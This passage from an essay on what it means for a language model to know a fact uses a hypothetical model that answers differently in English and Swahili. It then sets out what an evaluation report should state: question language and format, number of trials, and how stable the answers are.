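It also allows A to know something in English without knowing in Swahili that it does. Suppose a user tells A in Swahili that it answers "Baikal" when asked in English which lake is deeper, then asks whether it knows the answer in English. If A relies on its Swahili information, it should reply that the English answer is wrong. A's statements in one language can therefore be a poor guide to what it knows in another.

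A harder case for Greco would be a model that answered correctly 19 times in 20 in English but said, in English, that it was guessing. He could treat answering questions about lakes and assessing one's own answers as separate purposes. But if we can always divide purposes more finely, no case could count against the KK principle. Greco acknowledges a similar danger for the principle that people should base their beliefs on all their evidence, since someone could always claim that the neglected evidence wasn't available for the task.

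### What should a report of a model's knowledge state?

The report should give the language of the question, and the language of the answer if it is different. If researchers tested only English, the report should state this, because a reader could not tell from A's English answers that its Swahili answers differ.

It should also describe the form of the question, because guessing gives the right answer 50 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, 25 per cent on a four-option question, and usually much closer to zero on an open question. Readers also need to know which related questions the model answered. A model that agrees that Baikal is deeper but recommends the longer cable for Tanganyika gives much weaker evidence that it knows the fact than one that gets both right.

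To show how stable the answer is, the report should give the number of trials, the randomness setting, and whether the answer stayed the same under rewording and mild challenges. Even 20 trials leave considerable uncertainty. If 19 of the 20 answers are right, the usual confidence interval for the rate of correct answers runs from about 75 per cent to over 99 per cent. A full report on A might read: "Asked in English whether Baikal is deeper, with the lakes named in both orders, A answered correctly in 19 of 20 fresh conversations at an ordinary randomness setting. Asked in Swahili, it answered incorrectly in 18 of 20."

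Most facts won't need this much detail. If a model gives the right answer in every language its users speak, and its answers to related questions are consistent with that answer, we can simply say that the model knows the fact. Only the strictest version of the every-language rule could imply otherwise.
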